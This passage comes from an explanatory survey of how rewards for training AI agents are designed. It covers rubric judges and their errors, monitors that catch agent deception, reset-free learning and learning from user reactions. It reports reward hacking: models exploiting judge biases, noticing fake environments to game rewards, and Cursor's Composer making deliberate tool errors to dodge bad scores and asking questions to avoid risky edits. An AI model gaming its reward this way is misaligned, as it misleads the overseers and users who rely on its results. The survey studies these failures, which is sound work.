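Lang and Forré tried to make belief models more realistic by describing beliefs in terms of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball", since nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of states. If developers know that the evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, they can attribute the positive feedback to holding the ball rather than to what the hand actually did.

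They proved that feedback determines the goal if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. More precisely, every real combination of features must be a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator believes in after some observation. Suppose a lawyer always believes that a draft either secures delivery and limits liability or does neither. The ratings then show only the combined value of the two features. If some drafts lead the lawyer to believe that only one feature is present, the ratings can show their separate values.

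Developers do not need the exact belief model, as long as theirs is free of ambiguity and can express every goal and pattern of feedback that the true one allows. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large language model, but have not tested this.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that hand-written belief models do not carry over to open-ended tasks, so they give the evaluator more information instead. A second language model, the monitor, reads the full record of the agent's work and reports any deception it finds. A separate verifier checks the report against the record. If the report is correct, the monitor gets a reward and the agent gets a penalty. The monitor loses points for false accusations and missed deception, and it keeps learning along with the agent.

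The penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by deceiving the evaluator. In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, hiding errors looks 1 point better on average than logging them. Half of the attempts fail, so a monitor that catches every hidden failure has to take off more than 2 points each time. Li and colleagues proved that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the agent does not benefit from deception once the monitor has learned its best strategy. An imperfect verifier can be enough if its errors are small compared with the monitor's reward for a correct report.

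In tests with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method did 26.0% better than the strongest alternative at reducing deception in role-playing tasks. It also improved success without deception by 15.3% in question answering with a search tool and by 39.8% in a simulated online shop. The benefits persisted when the monitor was weaker than the agent.

A full record helps only if the evaluator can use it, as the time limits in Wen and colleagues' experiment show. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few full checks with many partial ones that take less effort, or letting evaluators question the agent about what they cannot see. In contract review, a monitor could catch an agent that claims to have read an email it never opened, but it could not find out whether the supplier plans to use the price clause, because the record of the agent's work doesn't include that.

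## Replacing the missing checker with expert criteria

Experts cannot read everything a model writes during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 12,519 medical questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in each of five passes, or about a million answers in all.

Experts can instead write down what a good answer should contain, and a language model can check every answer against their list. This list is called a rubric, a term from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that a judge can check separately with repeatable results. Because experts' time is expensive, developers often have other language models write the criteria too.

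### From criteria to a score

Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should not do. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met. In Mahmoud and colleagues' version, the reward is

(weights of good criteria met + weights of bad criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

Suppose a patient with a stent in an artery asks how often to have check-ups and whether this depends on the region. A small rubric might have four criteria.

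| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks where the patient lives | 5 | No | Yes |
| Gives a usual interval between check-ups | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the patient to stop taking prescribed tablets | −5 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | 15/20 = 0.75 | 15/20 = 0.75 |

Answer B contains dangerous advice but gets the same score as answer A, because asking about the region makes up for it. If the last weight were −20, A would get 0.86 and B 0.43. But a blank answer, which also avoids the dangerous advice, would then get 0.57. Rubric writers have to settle such trade-offs for answers they have not yet seen.

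Marking criteria only as met or not met also treats an omission like a mistake. An answer that gives no interval and one that gives a wrong interval both fail the second criterion. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores correct content as 1, missing content as 0 and wrong content as −1.

### Gains in medicine, science and search

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) used a separate rubric for each question to train models in medicine and science. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this and related work found that weighted rubrics gave better results than a single overall score from a judge.

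Zhu and colleagues tried to make criteria written by models more reliable. Three language models each proposed 20 to 30 criteria for a question. A fourth model removed errors and kept only the criteria that all three had proposed in some form. When all eight answers to a question got the same reward, which would normally teach the model being trained nothing, a judge compared the answers in pairs. It compared each pair in both orders, and the result counted only if the same answer won both times.

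They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,166 questions and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, the difficult part of a benchmark in which doctors wrote the criteria for each conversation. The table also shows its accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of research questions answered with yes, no or maybe.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 | 76.4 |
| Criteria from a single model | 23.56 to 26.02 | 71.6 to 72.6 |
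| Criteria that three models agreed on | 32.71 | 64.8 |
| The same, with −1 for wrong content | 36.40 | 71.6 |
| The same, with pairwise comparisons for ties | 38.98 | 71.8 |

The final score of 38.98 is slightly higher than that of GPT-5 Mini, one of the models that wrote the criteria. However, HealthBench-Hard is also scored with rubrics, so some of the gain may come from learning what rubrics usually reward. The lower PubMedQA score fits this explanation, and scores on two sets of medical multiple-choice questions rose by less than two points. But accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions with definite answers, rose from 42.0% to 59.4%. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

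Two medical experts, who did not know where the criteria came from, rated 99.3% of the agreed criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. This comparison covered only 17 questions.

Bansal and colleagues, who work at the investment company Vanguard, studied how far a small amount of expert judgement can go. Their model rewrites a user's question so that a search engine finds better documents. In finance, judging a rewrite may require knowledge of regulations and of a company's own vocabulary. Their method has four steps:

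1. Experts grade about 100 rewrites and explain their grades.
2. The researchers turn the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether the rewrite keeps the meaning of the question (0.35) and the important names and numbers (0.25).
3. They check that a language model using these criteria ranks rewrites as the experts did.
4. They train the model on a mixture of this rubric score and an automatic measure of the search results.

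With a pass-or-fail reward for finding the answer, rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups, and GRPO could learn nothing from the rest. A graded measure of the search results raised that share to 41.4%, and adding the rubric raised it to about 44%.

But more variation alone did not improve the searches. Without any rewriting, the answer was in the top three documents for 71.9% of questions. Training on the pass-or-fail reward lowered this to 68.0%, training on the graded measure alone left it at 71.9%, and the rubric raised it to about 74%. The experts' criteria therefore improved training modestly. The test used general-knowledge questions rather than financial documents, so it does not show that 100 graded examples would be enough in finance.

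### Errors by weak and strong judges

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of a rising rubric score is real improvement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in four separate runs, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers with the same rubrics. The panel's marks did not influence training.

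Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had not credited at the previous check but credited now. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it, and calculated

(weight of wrong new credits) / (weight of all new credits)

This measures what the model has just learned, leaving out criteria it already met.

| Field | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Wrong share of new credit |
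|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The model learns whatever earns credit, so a growing share of its progress came from the judge's mistakes, even though the judge agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points with the weak medical judge.

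The mistakes also affected scores on HealthBench, an outside test. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 and did not decline noticeably.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for stating something that the answer had only implied or left out. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

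The panel can also be wrong. When medical and science experts marked a separate set of answers, the strong training judge matched their marks about as well as the panel members did, while the weak judge did worse. Some of the 15% to 21% may be criteria that the panel got wrong or that reasonable judges disagree on. The rise from 39% to 65% is much harder to explain this way.

Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the same answers were without it. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, although the judge's scores kept rising.

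This test also showed that the model already had much of the ability it needed. The panel gave the untrained model's answers 0.75 when the model could read the medical rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. Much of what the model had to learn was apparently which points to include, rather than new medical knowledge.

### What the rubric leaves out

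Even a judge that marks every criterion correctly can reward a worse answer, because it checks only what is on the list. In the stent example, an answer could contain several false statements about diet and exercise without losing any points.

To separate such omissions from judge errors, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the medical model trained using the strong judge. The three panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics.

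| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to being correct or avoiding something undesirable. During training, the share of required content the model provided rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on correctness and avoidance fell slightly. Its answers became almost three times as long and included more false claims. People can easily list the facts an answer should mention, but they cannot list every way it could be wrong or misleading.

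This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training on rubrics with more penalties. They also told the judges working without a rubric to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That standard is reasonable but favours the untrained model. Judges with other instructions, or doctors, might have found a smaller difference.

A stronger judge helped even with this problem. In medicine, the overall rating fell about half as much with the strong judge as with the weak one, and in science it fell by only 0.31 points. But when the judges did not use the rubrics, they still preferred the untrained model in all four runs.

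A rubric for contract review would probably have the same weakness. A senior lawyer can easily write criteria such as "limits price increases" and "sets delivery dates". An agent could meet both and still add a clause that lets the supplier suspend deliveries whenever its own prices rise. The rubric would not penalise that clause unless someone had thought of it.

### Credit for missing content

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) studied one judge error, which they call vacuous credit, in more detail. In their example, which also involves check-ups after a stent, the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

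One such mistake can change which answer GRPO reinforces. Suppose a group contains only two answers. Answer A from the earlier table scores 0.75, and answer C, which includes a question about the region and an interval but no symptoms, scores 0.80. GRPO would reinforce C and discourage A. But if A mentions regional differences and the judge wrongly counts this as a question, A's score rises to 1.00 and GRPO reinforces A instead.

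To find out how often judges do this, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving only general remarks. Even then, GPT-4o-mini gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When the general remarks were deleted instead, the two judges gave credit to 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively.

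In their remedy, the judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. The developers also revise the rubric during training. For example, they might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". They accept a revision only if it keeps the original meaning and brings the judge closer to agreeing with a panel of stronger models. Criteria that the model often fails gain weight, within limits.

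With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised accuracy on PubMedQA from 72.4% with ordinary GRPO to 78.4%. It also raised the score on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard from 10.56 to 13.02, which is not comparable with ConRub-Med's overall score. An improved version of GRPO scored 76.6% and 13.28 without any changes to the rubric, so the advantage is uncertain, especially with one run per method.

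A new model trained only on the final rubric scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, barely better than with no training. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions helped because they addressed the mistakes the model was making at the time. If so, experts cannot expect one rubric to work equally well at every stage of training.

### Which flaws a model exploits

A model does not exploit all of a judge's many biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one bias at a time by adding 0.5 to the reward of any answer with a certain feature. The features were particular words, a particular format, good wishes to the user, and praise for the answer itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each bias on two sets of tasks.

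In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while the ordinary rubric score stopped rising or fell. On instruction-following tasks, this began at about step 116 for particular words but only at step 478 for self-praise. A bias tended to take effect sooner if the feature was more common in good answers early in training, because the model learned it along with the task. This pattern is suggestive at best, since it rests on only six cases.

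The damage also varied with the type of bias. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. A bonus for particular words reduced the final score to 44.4, while a bonus for self-praise reduced it to 36.1, well below the score before training.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a model will exploit first by multiplying how often the model produces a trick before training by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. A trick that appears in 1% of them and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 2.3 rewards per step. A trick that appears in 3% and works 60% of the time earns about 4.6, so the model should exploit it first even though the judge rejects it more often.

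In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the first trick to spread was the one with the highest product. The trick that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six of those runs. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. On these problems, an attempt that uses a trick is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO reinforces it strongly.

The model almost never produced the tricks on its own, so the researchers first trained it on examples of them. They also used mathematics problems with known answers, so nobody knows how well the prediction works for rubrics. Developers could still apply the same test before training. They could sample a contract agent's drafts, look for habits such as citing laws that do not apply, and measure how often the judge scores those drafts highly.

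### Feedback on where an answer went wrong

A rubric score is still a single number, although the judge usually learns much more about the answer. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses some of this extra information to train a model that writes small interactive web applications. Its rubrics describe what a user should be able to do, such as open a panel by clicking a button.

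An application gets 0 if its format or code is invalid, 0.1 if it fails to run, and between 0.2 and 1 otherwise, depending on how many requirements it misses and how serious the faults are. The environment also identifies the parts of the code that probably caused each fault. If the application scores below its group's average, the update gives those parts three times as much weight as the rest. If it scores above average, the update gives slightly more weight to the parts without faults.

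| Training | Average pass rate on MiniAppBench |
|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 26.85% |
| Reward only if every requirement is met | 27.00% |
| Graded reward | 33.00% |
| Graded reward and location of faults | 41.25% |

The all-or-nothing reward was almost useless, and locating the faults helped more than giving partial credit did. Locating faults eases the credit assignment problem, but the benefit depends on how the algorithm uses this information. A version that always discouraged the faulty parts, even in applications that were better than average, reached only 37.00%.

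A senior lawyer could give similar feedback by marking the price clause as the problem instead of lowering the whole draft's grade. But a fault in code can often be traced to its source, while the harm from a contract may come from how several clauses work together.

### How experts can sharpen a reward

*Putting Task Expertise into RL*, by the AI company Thinking Machines and academic collaborators, shows how much expert work can improve a reward that already looks objective. The team trained a model to turn business questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. The usual reward is 1 if the model's query returns the same result as an expert's query, and 0 otherwise.

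They first checked 2,500 tasks from BIRD, a widely used training dataset. At least one part was wrong in 61.1% of the tasks, and the supposedly correct query was wrong in 52.1%. OpenAI's o3 model helped with the check. When it reported an error, it was right 90.6% of the time, but it found only 24.5% of the errors that human experts found. The experts corrected the tasks, and a second expert verified each correction.

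The collaborators then trained the open-weight model Kimi-K2.6 on the corrected tasks, which was enough to reach 88.55% on a corrected test set. They also found two faults in the reward:

- A wrong query can return the right result by accident. One query calculated the average price of an item instead of the average total of an order, but every order in that database contained a single item. In a trial run, 32.8% of the rewarded queries were not fully equivalent to the correct one. The collaborators added a program that looks for such differences and a penalty of 0.2 when it finds one.
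- The model can ignore information it has been given. One task defined "sodium-free" as exactly zero sodium, but the model's query accepted anything under 5. The new reward requires the model to turn each such definition into an explicit condition and check its query against it, with a penalty of 0.1 if it does not.

With these changes, accuracy rose to 91.37%. It reached 92.97% when the model wrote 16 queries and chose one that gave the most common result. People score 92.96% on BIRD, though the comparison is approximate because the model's scores come from a corrected version of the test.

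This success depended on experts being able to establish the right answer. They could disagree at first about a query, but they could usually settle the disagreement by consulting the database and the wording of the question. Some parts of contract review are similar, such as checking whether a draft uses a defined term consistently or contains the delivery date the client asked for. Experts could write precise checks for those parts and leave the harder judgements to a rubric.

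### When experts disagree

Experts may not be able to establish an answer for some judgements. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety research proposals was better. They built the test because they expect that automating such research will require models to judge ideas whose value is hard to verify.

To make the experts' labels more reliable, the researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the test included only labels in which they reported strong confidence. Estimated agreement among people was still only 77% on the remaining 92 pairs. The best language model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time.

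A judge that guessed at random would score between about 40% and 60% on 92 pairs in 95% of tests. The model's result is at the edge of that range, and the human figure is far above it.

The test may underestimate both people and models. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model wrote little and could not search the web. The labels are also based on opinions about the proposals rather than results of the research, so a model that disagrees with them could sometimes be right.

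A model could still learn slowly from a judge that is right 60% of the time, if the judge's mistakes were random. Splitting the decision into criteria would make it easier to see where experts disagree, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give originality compared with feasibility.

Developers of a contract-review agent could follow Baig and colleagues and train only on drafts that lawyers feel confident about after discussing them. This would make the reward more consistent, but the agent would get no practice on difficult choices, such as how much compensation to give up for faster delivery. Those choices are often why a client wants a lawyer's advice.

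## Work that cannot be reset, replayed or scored quickly

Even a perfect judge would be of little use if the agent could attempt its task only once. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, and the guarantees for POMDPs are stated in terms of the number of episodes, all of which begin in a similar way. Hidden states and clear rewards therefore matter to a learner that can face similar situations many times. But the manufacturer in the contract example will sign its five-year supply contract only once.

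In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named three conditions that an environment must meet for an AI system to practise a task in it (quoted in Willison, 2025). It must be resettable, so that the system can start again; efficient, so that the system can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each attempt. A lawsuit fails the first two conditions even if everyone accepts the verdict as the score.

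The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that repeatable practice matters as much as checkable results. His main evidence was computer use, in which an agent operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Progress there had been slower than in mathematics and programming, even though it is often easy to check the result, such as whether the right item was ordered. Developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a codebase, but they cannot send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them.

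### Whether computer use is still slow

Computer use has largely caught up on short tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Three models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which covers an older and broader test, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and the best system at 90.2%.

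Longer tasks are still difficult. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Each has about 27 checkpoints on average, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The leaderboard site Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit, but the model fully completed only 41.7% of tasks. Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that run, so other models' scores are not directly comparable. Progress has been fast here too. OpenAI reports a partial-credit score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

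Dwarkesh had expected rapid improvement once AI systems could build accurate copies of common applications. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI bought hundreds of replica websites to develop and train ChatGPT Agent. But the models also improved in other ways, so the timing does not show that more practice caused the gains.

The slow start has several other possible explanations. Dwarkesh himself mentions that models see much less good visual material than text in their early training, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. In Artificial Analysis' results, the best models now lose points mainly by misreading the screen, which supports the idea that vision was an obstacle. Faults in the tests also caused some of the apparent failures. XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, fixed more than 300 problems in the original version, including ambiguous tasks and websites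 that had changed.

Longer tasks are also harder to complete. An agent that passes each of 27 checkpoints with 97% probability, independently of the others, completes only 44% of tasks. Computer use is therefore weaker evidence for Dwarkesh's argument than it seemed in June. A calculation of how many attempts a learner needs supports the argument better.

### The number of attempts

Suppose one version of an agent succeeds in 10% of attempts and a new version in 12%. To tell them apart, developers need roughly

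n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts with each version, where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates. The number 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is about 3,800 attempts per version. The table also shows how long the comparison would take a law firm that handles 100 lawsuits a year.

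| Success rates | Attempts per version | Time for both versions at 100 lawsuits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 4 years |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 14 years |
| 10% and 12% | 3,840 | 77 years |
| 10% and 11% | 14,750 | 295 years |

Developers could compare a 10% success rate with a 12% one in about 80 minutes if they used a simulator that ran 1,000 copies at once and each attempt took ten minutes. They can't test a business strategy this way because nobody can launch 3,800 companies to try it.

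The same chance variation affects training algorithms, even though they do not run a formal test before each update. Feedback more detailed than success or failure would reduce the number of attempts needed.

A simulator can also reduce the number of cases needed by giving both versions the same ones, so that neither gets easier cases. At best, when the new version wins every case the old one wins and another 2%, about 400 cases are enough. Real lawsuits do not allow this comparison, because nobody can argue the same case twice before a judge who has not heard it.

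### Robots that have to tidy up

Robotics researchers have studied learning without resets because otherwise a person has to put the robot and its objects back after each attempt. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) explains that ordinary training resets the environment every few hundred or thousand steps. In reset-free training, resets may happen every few hundred thousand steps, or only once at the start.

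In the experiments reported in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), standard algorithms did not learn the intended behaviour without resets. A robot that pushes an object into a corner, for example, may spend a long time there and learn little about its task.

*Leave no Trace* (2017) proposed training a second policy that returns the robot to its starting position, so that the robot alternately does the task and undoes it. *Don't Start From Scratch* (2022) used a similar method with real robots. In one task, each attempt to do or undo it lasted 20 steps, and a person reset the scene every 400 steps, or once every 20 attempts. The researchers still needed some manual resets because the robot sometimes got into situations it could not get out of.

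This approach fails if the agent cannot undo its actions. *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (2023) proves that an agent can learn well with few resets if every episode starts in a state from which some policy can avoid a reset. If this is true only of the first episode, then for any algorithm there is a problem in which the number of resets grows in proportion to the number of episodes. An agent that does not know the rules may make an early mistake that leaves it needing a reset in every later episode.

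Many steps in contract work cannot be undone. A lawyer can redraft a clause as often as necessary before the client signs, but cannot take back a remark that reveals how much the client is willing to pay. An agent can therefore practise drafting much more safely than negotiating.

### Changing conditions and late results

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that learning without resets is hard even when the tasks and the environment's rules stay the same. It adds that research on continual learning, where an agent faces a changing series of tasks, has generally assumed that resets are available. Professionals often have to work without resets while conditions change.

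Old results become less useful as conditions change. Suppose an agent handles 100 lawsuits a year, and its success rate falls by one percentage point a year as courts change their practice. Its developers estimate the current rate by averaging recent results. If they average the last 100 cases, the random error is about 3 points. Averaging the last 900 reduces the random error to 1 point, but the result is 4.5 years out of date on average, so it is 4.5 points too high. The total error is smallest with about 260 cases, when it is typically 2.3 points. However long the developers wait, they cannot use this method to reliably distinguish a current rate of 10% from one of 12%. They could make a more accurate estimate if they knew how quickly conditions were changing.

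Late results cause a similar problem. Policy-gradient methods work best with attempts by the current policy, but after each update, the earlier attempts come from an older policy. If a model drafts a supply contract that leads to a dispute in its fourth year, the developers have probably replaced that model several times by the time of the verdict. Ten rounds of attempt, verdict and update would take 40 years. Earlier signals, such as a lawyer's opinion, speed up learning but bring back the problems of a proxy reward.

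### Copies of software and workplaces

The most direct remedy is to copy the software that the agent will use. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from AI companies and startups that build training environments. They cite about $20,000 for a replica of a website, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of the messaging program Slack. Tasks usually cost another $200 to $2,000 each. At $20,000 each, 300 website replicas would cost $6 million, which a large AI company can afford.

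Quality is a bigger obstacle than price. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many replicas are too buggy to be useful. They also cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computing to train on each task, so a cheap but faulty task can waste more money than it saves.

Programming is easier because developers can duplicate a real codebase exactly. Cursor, a company that makes a programming editor, creates tasks for its Composer 2.5 model by having an agent delete a feature from a codebase. The model then has to rebuild the feature, and the existing tests provide the reward. Training on these tasks at large scale also led to unexpected reward hacking as the model became more capable.

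Replicas make the environment repeatable again, and they provide a clear reward if a program can check the final result, as in Microsoft's ThinkingBox. Neither benefit extends fully to the people involved. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor write that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

A model may also behave differently in a replica. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that models sometimes notice that an environment is fake and try tricks to get a better reward. High scores in replicas therefore need to be confirmed on real work. In a November 2026 test reported in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the organisation's standard for employees on its own tasks.

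### Learned simulators

Developers can train a network to predict what each action would lead to, and let the agent practise on the predictions instead of on copies of the environment. Dwarkesh gives the example of EfficientZero, a program that would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after both had played for two hours. For each step it takes in the real game, the program simulates dozens of steps.

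A learned model of the environment can also help when resets are rare. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024) tested this on eight simulated tasks in which robots moved around or handled objects. The agents alternated between doing the task, returning to the start and exploring. Agents with a learned model did better than earlier reset-free methods without one.

Dwarkesh suggests that language models could do something similar for office work, and he calls this dreaming. After working for a company, a model would write training environments based on what it had seen there and practise in them. He considers this much more speculative, because a whole workplace is far harder to simulate than a game.

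Such a simulator would make the environment repeatable only as far as its predictions were right. It could generate a million imaginary lawsuits from the records of 50 real ones, but the imaginary ones would add no evidence about how judges decide. The agent could also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. The reward would be no clearer, because the simulator would have to predict the verdict too.

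### Learning from users' reactions

Developers can also train a model on what happens when people use it. Cursor has described two examples in unusual detail. The first is Tab, which suggests the next change while a programmer is typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simple reward:

- 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion
- −0.25 if the programmer rejects it
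- 0 if the model suggests nothing

If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only if p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on other factors, such as the size of the suggestion.

Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions would hardly change if people used the editor as much as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model seems mainly to have learned when not to make a suggestion.

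Composer, Cursor's programming agent, works on longer tasks. Its developers turn users' reactions into rewards and can release a new version as often as every five hours, after checking that it does no worse on their tests. In a comparison based on real use, the share of its edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Training on real use also led to two kinds of reward hacking:

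- The developers at first discarded attempts in which Composer used a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make such errors deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, so that it never received a bad score. The developers then counted these errors as failures.
- Composer got no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Without a correction, it would have edited less and less. The developers noticed the trend and changed the reward.

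In the second case, the penalty for asking was too small, so the agent asked even when it should have acted. The agent in the tiger problem that never listens makes the opposite mistake.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulated test, because users complain when their work does not get done. This helps with faults that users notice, but programmers usually react within an hour, before some bugs have appeared, so their reactions are still a proxy based on incomplete information. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed that users can also be satisfied with answers that are not good.

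Learning from deployment therefore relies on volume to make up for having no clear reward and no way to repeat the same situation. Tab receives over 400 million requests a day, so 7,680 requests, the number of attempts needed to tell 10% from 12%, arrive in less than two seconds, although only some requests lead to a suggestion. A law firm with a few hundred contracts a year lacks that volume.

Dwarkesh adds that successful products of this kind have learned the same thing from millions of users, rather than something different from each one. An agent that reviews contracts for one manufacturer would need to learn from a handful of conversations. Cursor's developers are exploring ways to adapt Composer to individual organisations. They also expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result.

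### Self-distillation from experience

A language model can learn a lot from one long session, but it normally loses this knowledge when the session ends. Keeping every session in its context would take too much memory. Dwarkesh calculates that Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes per token of context, or 320 gigabytes for a million tokens.

In on-policy self-distillation, a model learns from a teacher copy of itself that has extra information. This can transfer some of the knowledge into the model's parameters. The information can come from experience instead of a worked solution. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) gives error messages and written critiques as examples. In Dwarkesh's proposal, the teacher has everything the model saw in a long session.

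For a token yₜ in the model's own attempt, the reward is in effect

rₜ = log [π(yₜ | x, c, earlier tokens) / π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)]

where x is the task and c is the feedback. If the feedback raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the probability to 0.05, the reward is about −1.4. The model thus gets a separate signal for each token, instead of one score for the whole attempt.

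It seems important for a model to learn from its own attempts. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that this worked substantially better than training the model on text written by the teacher, because the model learned to avoid the mistakes it was making. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a related method that uses the improved answers a model gives after a critique to train its first attempts.

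Dwarkesh points out that his proposal needs no outside score, but many current versions of the method still depend on outside information. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) gives the teacher the correct solution, so it needs an answer key. The variants in *A Brief Overview* (2026) include one that uses a pass-or-fail score and another that relies on agreement among several of the teacher's own attempts.

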